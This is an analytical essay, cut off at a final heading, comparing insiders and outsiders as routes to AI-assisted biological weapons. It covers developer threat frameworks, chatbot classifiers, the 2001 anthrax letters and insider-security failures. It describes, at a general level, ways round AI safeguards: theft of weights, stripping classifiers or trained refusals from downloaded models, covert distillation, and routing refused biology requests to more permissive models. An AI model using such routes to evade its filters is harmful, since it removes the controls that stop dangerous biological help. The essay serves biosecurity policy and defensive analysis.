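# Insiders and outside attackers as two routes to AI-enabled biological weapons

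## The two routes and what separates them

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone releases on purpose to harm people, animals or plants. Building one takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and one person rarely has all three. AI systems that help biologists search the literature, plan experiments and design proteins could also help someone build such a weapon. In 2023 a White House order called for tests of whether AI makes biological weapons easier for newcomers to build, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

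AI assistance could lead to biological harm by two routes. An insider, whom an institution trusts with pathogens, data or AI models, could misuse them deliberately or enable harm through carelessness. A hostile outsider could use, steal or break into things that nobody entrusted to them. People disagree about which route deserves more attention, and the answer affects which safeguards to prioritize, because background checks on laboratory staff do nothing to stop an outsider with a chatbot, while chatbot filters do little to stop a virologist who already has the knowledge they block.

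An insider is someone with authorised access to the pathogen, data, model or equipment, and an outsider is someone without it. Some official definitions are wider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. A technician whom the laboratory dismissed last year is still an insider by that definition, but by the narrower one is now an outsider who knows the building. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing controls, because an employer can cancel a key card but can't take back what someone has learned.

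### Inside what?

The meaning of "insider" and "outsider" depends on what the person is inside or outside of. For biological weapons, that could be at least three things, and a person inside one may be outside another.

The oldest boundary is the one around the laboratory and its materials. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, described the insider threat as misuse by people who have access through their jobs, education or training. This includes students and technicians as well as senior scientists. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on a US list of the most dangerous. An institution must register before holding them, and its staff must pass a federal security check, under rules that the government tightened after the anthrax letters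 of 2001. Even so, this boundary is less secure than the one around a store of plutonium. Most select agents also occur in nature, as NSABB pointed out, and an exact inventory is hard to keep because living material multiplies.

The AI system also has a boundary, which is harder to place. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, separates unauthorised access from unauthorised use. Unauthorised access generally means breaking into a system one was never allowed to enter, for instance to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Unauthorised use means using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose, for instance by writing prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse.

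Insiders are better defined as people to whom a company gives access that it withholds from the public, since a literal reading of that distinction would count everyone with a chatbot account as an insider. They include employees who can reach the weights and contractors who work with versions that lack the usual safety classifier, a filter that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous content. Customers with trusted access, whose identity and institution the company has checked before switching on fuller capabilities, are insiders to a lesser degree. Members of the public, who use the model only through its filters, are outsiders. The inner group can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 contract workers had access to the company's models without the biological filters applied to the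 public, though a later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a customer's specification. Chan and colleagues treat this step as a control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the order and the person who placed it. Under the US rules that Batalis described in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), suppliers to federally funded projects had to attest that they screened each sequence for risk and considered whether the customer had a legitimate use for it. The supplier's staff are insiders at this step, and so are customers it has checked and accepted. But acceptance depends on the purpose as well as the person, so a customer with a good reason for one order may have none for the next.

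Suppose a researcher named Ana works with a select agent at a university. She has passed the federal check and can enter the freezer room, so she is inside the laboratory. At home she uses the same filtered chatbot as the public, so she is outside the AI system. When she orders DNA through the university, the supplier is dealing with a known institution and a plausible project, but if she ordered privately, she would be a stranger to the supplier. The university later joins an AI company's trusted access programme, and Ana can then get answers that the model refuses to give the public. Her skills and intentions have not changed, but she is now inside the AI system because an administrator added her name to a list. Ben, who grades chatbot answers for a contractor, is also inside the AI system because he works with an unfiltered model every day, but he has never been in a laboratory.

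### Deliberate and accidental

Batalis divides the subject by intention alone, into a pathway where a malicious actor sets out to cause harm and one where legitimate research ends in a laboratory accident. Access is a separate question, since the malicious actor could be an outsider or an insider. Classifying cases by both intention and access gives four combinations, though very few cases would be accidents caused by outsiders.

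| | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | A technician takes a sample from the freezer, meaning to hurt people with it. | A researcher shares data with a partner and has no idea that the partner wants it for a weapon. |
| **Outsider** | A stranger with no training asks a public chatbot to help plan an attack. | Nearly empty: an amateur might make something harmful at home by mistake, but that is an accident and not a weapon. |

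The researcher in the table is an unwitting insider, someone whose work serves a harmful end that they neither know of nor intend. Ordinary carelessness belongs in the same cell. CISA separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from people who make a mistake. Its examples are letting someone follow you through a secure door and clicking a link in a fraudulent email, and an outsider may well be involved in both. Building a weapon takes someone who means harm, so an insider's mistake usually leads to one only when another person exploits it, and the event then belongs to both routes. Collusion, CISA's term for insiders knowingly working with someone outside, joins the routes more directly.

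Biosecurity, as Chan and colleagues use the term, mainly means preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, while biosafety concerns accidental exposure or release during legitimate research. Some measures serve both, but others serve only one, and Batalis gives an example of each. Better methods for tracing an outbreak to its source may deter an attacker, who fears getting caught. Conditions on federal research grants apply to scientists who seek those grants, but not to attackers or privately funded laboratories.

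Dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also cause harm, does not fit neatly into the grid. NSABB used a narrower term, "dual use research of concern", for work that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied by others" to threaten health, agriculture or the environment. The words "by others" describe a case in which an insider does the work in good faith and someone else does the harm, perhaps years later and with only the published paper. The misuse can also begin very close to the original work, as when researchers took an AI model for drug discovery and within hours used it to list toxic molecules.

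The two fields that meet here use the term "adversarial attack" differently. In machine learning, it is an input crafted to make a model err, such as the altered DNA sequences Chan and colleagues mention, which lead a classifier to the wrong prediction. In the comparison of insiders and outsiders, it means any attack by a hostile party from outside, including the theft of a pathogen from a laboratory without the use of a computer.

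### Two kinds of AI tool

General language models and biological AI tools help in different ways, and probably help different people. A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, works in ordinary language. It can explain a paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. Its input is typically a sequence or a structure, as is much of its output.

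That difference determines what developers can do about misuse. They can train a language model to refuse harmful requests because the wording often reveals the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues explain that biological tools have no representation of intent and can't refuse, so preventing misuse depends on controls around the model, above all on who may use it.

Anyone can get access to many of these tools. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its compilers assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. That percentage must come from a small number of tools, so it is weak evidence. Still, once a developer has published a model's weights, insiders no longer have access that outsiders lack, and the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

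Openly available biological tools can still be hard to use. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that a user typically has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, work at a command line, write scripts and interpret technical output. Until recently, these demands were a fair reason to associate biological tools with trained people and chatbots with everyone else. AI agents, which are language models that can plan and operate other software, weaken that reason. The Forum cites tests in which agents already managed the first steps of selecting and running biological tools.

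It separates two dangers. AI agents may lower the barrier to entry, so that more people can do what experts already do. They may also raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do what nobody could do before. As a rough first guess, the lower barrier applies to outsiders and the higher ceiling to insiders, but this assumes that outsiders are novices and insiders are experts, which is often false.

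Researchers usually measure such help as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means at hand. They estimate it by giving the same tasks to two comparable groups, only one of which has access to the model. The result depends on what the other group may use instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) stresses that it also depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks the researchers choose. A model therefore has no single uplift figure. Results from untrained volunteers working at a keyboard are weak evidence of how much a model would help Ana, who starts from a much higher baseline and has a laboratory.

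### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, with what aim, access and skill, and where someone could stop them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to draw up a similar description, called a threat profile, before they train a model. It covers the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model and how that use would lead to harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead has separate headings for what a model can do, who might misuse it and the conditions under which they could.

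Most published descriptions of threat actors focus on skill and money and include very little about access. Zhang collected every such description from the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, OpenAI's policy describes "novice" actors with a basic technical background, Google DeepMind's describes "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft's distinguishes people with a general science education from those with a doctorate. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no specific actor. None of the passages identifies actors by what they are authorised to access. Zhang's own proposal has six attributes (technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time) and does not list authorised access separately. Research on the theft of model weights is an exception. The RAND Corporation, a US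 research organisation, ranked the attackers an AI company should prepare for on five levels and put insiders on the third, alongside cybercrime syndicates.

To compare the two routes, the table has separate lines for access and for where someone might notice the attempt. It describes each part for one typical insider and one typical outsider, both acting deliberately.

| Part | Typical insider | Typical outsider |
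|---|---|---|
| Actor | A scientist or technician at a laboratory that holds select agents | A person with no laboratory training and no institution |
| Aim | Often personal gain or a grievance against the employer | Harm to strangers, for a cause or for notoriety |
| Access | Pathogens, equipment and the institution's account with a DNA supplier | A public chatbot, open-source tools and published papers |
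| Skill | Trained in at least part of the work | None to begin with; must learn it or recruit someone |
| What AI adds | Speed, troubleshooting and help outside their own speciality | Explanation and correction that would otherwise take a teacher |
| Where someone could notice | Vetting before hiring, colleagues, access and stock records | The AI company's filters and logs, the DNA supplier, the police |

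The two columns differ almost completely in the last row. An AI company may be the first to notice an outside attacker but may never learn of an insider, who can do most of the work without a chatbot or ask it questions that look like routine work. Chan and colleagues make the related point that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model itself less effective.

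Real people will not always match either column. A cleaner with a pass to the freezer room is an insider with no scientific skill. A virologist who has left the profession is a highly skilled outsider who may need a laboratory far more than a chatbot's explanations. Evidence about novices therefore does not automatically apply to outsiders, or evidence about experts to insiders.

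## The case for putting outsiders first

People who put outsiders first argue that most of those who would use a biological weapon have never known how to make one, and that AI could now teach them. OpenAI calls this "novice uplift". Fortune (2025) reported that the company feared its models, without safeguards, would soon let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, found the same worry among US security specialists, who described AI as "lowering the barrier to entry for small, non-state actors". On this view, the number of people who could attempt an attack grows as public chatbots improve, while insiders remain few and their employers monitor them.

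### A larger pool of attackers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people have a basic scientific education and another 10,000 work with dangerous pathogens and already have the skill to spread a deadly disease. If one in a million people in each group would do so if they could, there would be ten potential attackers among the outsiders and an average of 0.01 among the insiders. If AI gave all ten outsiders the skill they lack, they would outnumber the potential attackers among insiders by a thousand to one. The real figures will be different, but far more people have a science degree than have access to a secure laboratory.

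The result depends heavily on what share of novices AI can take all the way to a working weapon. If it is one in ten thousand, the ten outsiders become an expected 0.001 successful attackers, and the insiders are the larger group again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, does not specify this share. A model reaches its "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. In the example, outsiders matter a thousand times as much as insiders if the share is 100%, and a tenth as much if it is 0.01%.

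The example also assumes that insiders and outsiders are equally likely to want to attack, and the record of past attacks is too limited to show whether they are. Years of training among colleagues may screen out some people who want to kill strangers. If so, the example overstates the danger from insiders.

Lack of skill has plausibly held back most would-be attackers, but this is hard to prove, because someone who never tried leaves no evidence of whether they lacked the skill, the materials or any serious wish to attack. In explaining how it built threat scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more definite, and describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. But it is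 referring to the expertise of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that could stand in for one of them would mainly help a team that already had money and trained scientists, so the policy is only weak evidence that lack of skill holds novices back.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that insiders are few and watched. This is reasonable for laboratories that hold select agents, where staff must pass a federal check, but much less so for AI companies. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's contract workers used its models for eleven months without the biological filters that apply to the public. The later review was reassuring, but the filters would not have blocked a harmful request during those months.

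The number of insiders is also growing, partly because companies are worried about outsiders. As a company tightens the restrictions on its public model to keep outsiders from misusing it, more scientists need exemptions to do legitimate work. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google is expanding access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and that its safety framework treats such releases as "low-risk".

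### The attacker that AI companies plan for

AI companies have built the outsider argument into their safeguards. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic wrote that its biological classifier exists to keep novices from information that would put known, potentially catastrophic weapons within their reach. For this reason, the company explained, the classifier had "by design" largely let through work by trained researchers on new toxins.

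The current frameworks of the three largest US developers start from similar attackers:

| Developer | Attacker at the main threshold | What the model helps them do | Attacker at a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | A well-resourced team developing a new weapon |
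| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or an AI system that does all the laboratory work itself |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause severe harm in one of the company's reference scenarios | None for biological weapons |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker by education. Their novice is not a complete beginner and might be an engineer or a chemist, so the pool is smaller than everyone with a chatbot but still very large. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the attacker by resources, so an unemployed virologist with a rented garage counts as a low-resourced actor but not a novice. OpenAI is the most explicit about what it fears from this group, which is more frequent terror attacks by people who do not work for a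 state.

Malicious insiders get much less attention. Anthropic's policy discusses them only at its threshold for AI that can automate the work of top research teams, where it recommends controls on everyone up to the chief executive. In May 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed the security standard it now applies at the novice threshold to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Google says that it watches for future risks of insider misuse, but that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now.

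This agreement is probably weak evidence that outsiders are the greater danger. A developer writes its framework to decide how to release its own product, so it concentrates on people whom the product might help and its filters might stop. Time published a complaint that the field is "overly focused" on a lone virus terrorist and neglects states and organised groups.

Anthropic has already extended its safeguards somewhat beyond novices. Its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance for its newest ones. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered a wide range of dual-use biology and also blocked a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by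 about 85% in August 2026, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Any extension of the filters beyond novices restricts working scientists, most of whom have no harmful purpose.

### What security experts believe

The best-known evidence that experts share the concern is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, published in September 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In it, 70% of respondents said AI meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development or soon will, with 33% saying it already does and 37% expecting it to within two to three years. Another 12% thought AI was unlikely ever to have that effect. For biological and chemical weapons, 52% said AI favours attack and 12% said it favours defence.

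The survey had 111 respondents, most of them current or former US officials, but the section on biological and chemical weapons was optional and only 25 people answered it, so the 70% represents 17 or 18 people. News coverage omitted this detail. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) presented the 70% as the finding of a survey of more than 100 experts. The Institute recruited respondents through professional networks, and it warns in its report that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

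The 25 were mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their opinion is still worth having. But the specialists who know best how hard the practical work is may disagree. Melissa Hopkins, who advises the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on emerging technology, was surprised by how far the respondents agreed. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports her saying that people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less about the risk.

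The survey provides little evidence on whether to put insiders or outsiders first. Respondents agreed that AI's main danger lies in lowering the barrier for less skilled actors, among whom they included states. They disagreed about who the main threat was. Some named small non-state groups, and others named state programmes large enough to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The survey supports the claim that AI widens access, but it doesn't show that experts rank the lone outsider first.

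A larger survey has the same gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate covers much more than biology and does not distinguish between kinds of attacker.

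### Can a novice learn laboratory work from text?

The main objection to the outsider view is that biology is partly a manual skill. Someone can follow a laboratory protocol exactly and still fail, because many steps depend on technique that written instructions can't convey. Scientists usually learn these steps in person from someone who has already mastered them. One respondent to the Institute's survey called the design of pathogens exciting and scary but "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens", store them and spread them effectively.

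Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also argues that a research protocol written by a model still needs a person who can carry it out, and that person needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a line in 2026 in its ability to design a weapon, but argues that the next line, between the digital design and the physical weapon, matters more. Panjabi judged that, as of October 2026, AI had "not yet dissolved those barriers".

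Defenders of the outsider view reply that the barrier may not last. Another respondent to the survey "wouldn't read today's limits into tomorrow's capabilities", because the technology is advancing so quickly. Defenders also argue that a chatbot offers more than a recipe. A novice whose experiment fails can describe what happened and ask what to try next, and answering such questions is a large part of what a supervisor does. OpenAI's definition of the risk accordingly includes skill-building and help with laboratory work as well as expert knowledge.

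Attackers might also stop needing manual skill. Panjabi lists cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, among the places where a digital capability becomes a physical one. OpenAI's highest biological threshold includes a model that completes the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. Such a model would greatly weaken the objection about manual skill, although the attacker would still have to get access to the equipment and get past whoever runs it.

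These replies show how the barrier could fall, but not that it has. Google said in July 2026 that its models had not reached its critical threshold, according to Axios. Panjabi proposes watching for people without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, and for proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Trials of novices in real laboratories are the most direct way to find out whether the barrier has fallen.

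The objection means that, for now, the share of novices who could succeed is smaller, though still above zero. This seriously weakens the argument from numbers, which needs the share to be reasonably high. But with ten million people in the pool, even a small share could produce an attacker.

### Outsiders who break in

Other outsiders might bypass the public chatbot and break into an AI company to steal model weights, or into a laboratory's computers to steal data. Unlike the novice, such an intruder is likely to be a skilled, well-funded group, and its aim may be profit or espionage rather than a weapon. It gains a model without the developer's safeguards, or research that the laboratory never published. The organisation's own security staff are best placed to notice the break-in.

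Google uses this difference to justify moderate security. It argues that the actors who would gain most from its models have low to medium resources and are unlikely to manage a theft that RAND places at the third of its five levels of attacker. Google therefore recommends security a little above the second level, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic similarly recommends precautions against "opportunistic" theft at its novice threshold. For models that could help a well-resourced team make something new, it suggests security at about RAND's fourth level.

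The weak point in Google's reasoning is that the thief and the attacker may be different people. A capable group could steal the weights for commercial reasons and then sell, lose or publish them. Someone who could never have broken into Google would then have the model. Google recognises that a leak could be "highly damaging", but still bases its recommendation mainly on what the eventual attacker could steal alone.

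A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found seven China-based AI laboratories covertly distilling Claude since February 2026, usually through fraudulent accounts. In Anthropic's own research, a copy could acquire dangerous biological capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over, so the copy has none unless its developer adds them.

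Someone who breaks into a laboratory's computers gets information but no living material, and would still need a place to work and someone able to do the work. But the data may be more valuable than it used to be, because it can be used to train an AI model. Bettelheim and Owens report researchers' warning that models trained on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Training such a model takes expertise, so this kind of intruder has little in common with the novices who are supposed to make up most of the pool.

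### Models that anyone can download

An open release gives everyone what a thief of model weights would get. With a closed model, each request goes to computers that the developer controls. The developer can block the question or the answer, keep a record, close the account and tighten the filter later. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't do any of these things.

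The classifier is usually a separate program, so a user who runs only the model can leave it out. Training builds refusals into the weights, so they come with the download. But Google's framework warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove the safeguards trained into a model as well as those around it.

This makes the outsider problem worse and weakens the companies' main answer to it. A filter on one model stops only people who have no comparable model to turn to. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists whose developer had set it up to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Those users were trained researchers, but switching models takes no biological skill, so a novice could do it too.

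Open models can also lower the safety standard for closed ones. When Google decides whether a release is acceptably safe, it considers what other public models can already do. Under its framework, a release probably adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available with few safeguards. This reasoning is sensible for one company considering one release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. An outsider's remaining obstacles are then the DNA, equipment and laboratory on Panjabi's list, which AI companies mostly don't control.

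## The case for putting trained insiders first

A scientist at a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens already has the materials, equipment and training that an outsider with a chatbot still needs. Harvard's Belfer Center lists insider threats among the things that can weaken these physical barriers to misuse. If these barriers stop most attacks, it makes sense to worry first about the few people who are already past them, at least one of whom has probably carried out an attack.

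### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated postal centre stayed closed until 2005. The notes in the envelopes included the line "Death to America", which suggested that foreign terrorists had sent them.

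The FBI came to believe that the sender was an insider. By 2007 its investigators had traced the spores to a single flask at USAMRIID, the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked there since 1980, had created its contents and looked after it. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Ivins had sent the letters, and prosecutors prepared charges. He died by suicide that July before they could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

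The case against Ivins relied heavily on his access. Investigators had considered more than 1,000 people, including Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher who was publicly under suspicion from 2002. After identifying the flask, they cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms that held it. The Department of Justice says they then ruled out everyone except Ivins who could have reached it. The access that makes an insider dangerous therefore also puts the insider on a short list of suspects, although investigators took about six years to draw up the list in this case.

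The link to the flask is weaker than the Department's account suggests. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found genetic similarities that were consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic evidence. Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI responded that "the totality of the investigative process" had decided the case, as quoted in CIDRAP's *NRC*.

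A panel of mostly psychiatrists later read Ivins's medical records and the FBI's files, and found the case against him persuasive. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that this review might be the closest substitute for a trial. But the Justice Department had asked for the review, and the panel's chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation.

Even if Ivins was innocent, the spores in the letters probably came, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory. The National Research Council's committee agreed that they belonged to the Ames strain. Scientists isolated that strain in Texas in 1981, and there is no record of another natural outbreak of it. The sender could have stolen the spores or got them from an insider, but the simplest explanation is that the sender was an insider acting alone.

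### Warning signs at the Army laboratory

If Ivins did send the letters, the Army had missed several chances to keep him away from anthrax. CBS News' *Panel* reported in March 2011 that the psychiatrists concluded he would have lost his security clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if the Army had known about his history of mental illness. Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms, but he had signed waivers letting the Army see his records and had named a psychiatrist whom the background investigators never interviewed.

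Other clues were already in the Army's files. In *WMD and Insider Threats*, Gustavson describes a talk by the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten, who said that Ivins had written question marks beside questions about mental illness on his clearance forms. Nobody asked what the marks meant. His therapists had sent letters that should have caused concern, but nobody read them because of their "length and illegibility".

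Ivins's colleagues had also seen warning signs. Bunn and Sagan (2017), in *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack*, write that he emailed a colleague about his increasingly dangerous paranoia and imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man working with anthrax. People at the laboratory dismissed such remarks as harmless eccentricity. When one employee told Ivins's boss she was afraid Ivins would attack her, the boss did nothing. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house.

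These signs are much easier to recognize in hindsight. The psychiatrists knew whose records to examine, while an employer has to assess everyone, and very few people with a psychiatric history ever hurt anybody. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) warns that no available test can identify such rare people without also excluding many good candidates. The Army failed to use information it had, but that information may not have singled out Ivins before 2001.

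### Why organisations miss insiders

The Army's failures were not unusual. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two political scientists who study nuclear security, collected similar ones from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe ten mistakes:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Assuming that only other organisations have disloyal staff | India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, kept her Sikh bodyguards after a military operation against Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of them killed her. |
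| Relying on background checks | In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers to make them help, and escaped with £26 million. |
| Expecting people to act on red flags | Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years and still got good reviews. In 2009 he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood. |
| Ruling out conspiracies | In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons site tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. |
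| Trusting a single safeguard | Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated all of them without leaving signs that a normal inspection would catch. |
| Ignoring workplace culture and grievances | Guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee had grown used to false alarms. In 2012 three protesters, one an 82-year-old nun, reached the wall of a uranium store. |
| Forgetting that insiders know the security system | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database to see whether it was investigating him. |
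| Assuming that staff follow the rules | Managers at Y-12's security contractor told the guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. |
| Watching only for malice | Ivins may have wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, with no intention of killing anyone. |
| Neglecting plans for when prevention fails | In 2010 a Japanese nuclear regulator feared that a drill for a nuclear accident after an earthquake would alarm residents. The local government practised for heavy snow instead. |

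Ivins is an awkward example, as Bunn and Sagan partly admit. Mailing anthrax to strangers is a deliberate attack, whatever the sender's motive. But Ivins had no sympathy for al-Qaeda, so a check for links to terrorists would have found nothing.

Several of the mistakes happen because raising the alarm is unpleasant for the person who does it. Removing Hasan would have required a long, cumbersome procedure, and his superiors knew that he would soon move to another base. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study looked only at people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show how many employees who cause such concern never harm anyone.

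Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate failure, so the cases can't show how common insider attacks are. Their evidence on nuclear theft is stronger. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. But this may not carry over to biology. Someone who wants material for a nuclear bomb has to get it out of a guarded building, which almost requires inside help. Most dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, and DNA suppliers sell by post, so an outsider who wants a biological weapon may not need an insider.

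### The bird flu debate

In *Lessons not learned*, Culp (2013) argues that biologists and their regulators overlooked insiders even after the anthrax letters. The main example is a dispute in the winter of 2011–12 over two US-funded studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could become more transmissible. The virus rarely infects people, but the World Health Organization estimated that it killed 59% of those who caught it. At least one of the studies appeared to have produced a strain that might spread easily between people.

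The argument that followed was mostly about whether to publish. Commentators feared that the papers would give terrorists a blueprint, and NSABB unanimously recommended that journals limit what they printed. Flu researchers around the world paused similar work for a year. Culp found almost no mention of the possibility that a scientist might misuse the virus. The Australian immunologist Ian Ramshaw was one of the few to raise it, saying "It's the disgruntled researcher who is dangerous." When a major journal finally printed one of the studies, it added six commentaries, and the closest any of them came to mentioning this risk was a passing reference to "accidental or malicious release".

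The omission matters because withholding a paper does nothing about the people who wrote it, who already have the results and the virus. Culp wants scientists who do the riskiest work to accept the kind of scrutiny that nuclear weapons staff undergo. NSABB and the National Research Council had both rejected that idea in 2009, partly for fear of driving talent away, but Culp saw hardly any evidence for that fear. Culp's own evidence, from the bird flu debate, shows that experts can forget about insiders soon after a famous attack. It can't show that insiders were a bigger danger than terrorists, because a danger that people neglect to discuss can still be small.

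### From the laboratory to AI

No trained insider is publicly known to have used AI to build a biological weapon. The argument that AI makes such people more dangerous has three parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The central claim is that a modest amount of help makes more difference to someone who already has most of the skills needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and fails if any step fails. A novice with a 10% chance at each step has a 0.001% chance of completing all five. If AI doubles the novice's chance at every step, the overall chance rises 32-fold, but only to about 0.03%. A specialist has a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 10% chance at the fifth, which is outside their field, so their overall chance is about 7%. If AI raises the chance at the fifth step to 50%, the specialist's overall chance rises to about 33%.

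But there are many more novices. The earlier example had ten would-be attackers among the outsiders and an average of 0.01 among the insiders. With those numbers and these chances, AI adds about 0.003 successful attackers to each group. The two routes would then be about equally worrying, and a small change in any of the assumptions could make one more worrying than the other.

Figures are scarce. The closest thing to official support is a national threat assessment that Denmark's biosecurity centre published in June 2026. Sørensen, in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a post on a personal blog, reports its conclusion that AI offers limited advantage to people without a professional background but significant advantage to competent ones, above all in developing new weapons. The two chatbot studies that Sørensen says it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so its view of novices may be out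 of date. "Competent" also covers state weapons programmes and trained people without access to a laboratory, not only insiders. The conclusion is a judgement, and measuring how much AI helps experts would require trials in which experts take part.

The argument also holds that a legitimate job makes dangerous requests look ordinary. Suppose Ana, the university researcher who works with a select agent, secretly wants to hurt people. Sørensen points out that a working scientist asks a model a hundred everyday questions, which other scientists ask thousands of times a day for good reasons. A filter can't block those questions without making the model useless to biologists, and Ana has no reason to mention her purpose.

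The evidence for this part is Anthropic's account of its classifier, which by design let through most toxin work by trained researchers. A malicious scientist would probably pass as easily as an honest one. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the classifier's only input is the request. Unlike an anonymous outsider, Ana leaves a record if she uses an account in her own name, and investigators could later use it to narrow down their suspects, as they did with access to the flask.

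### Staff of AI companies

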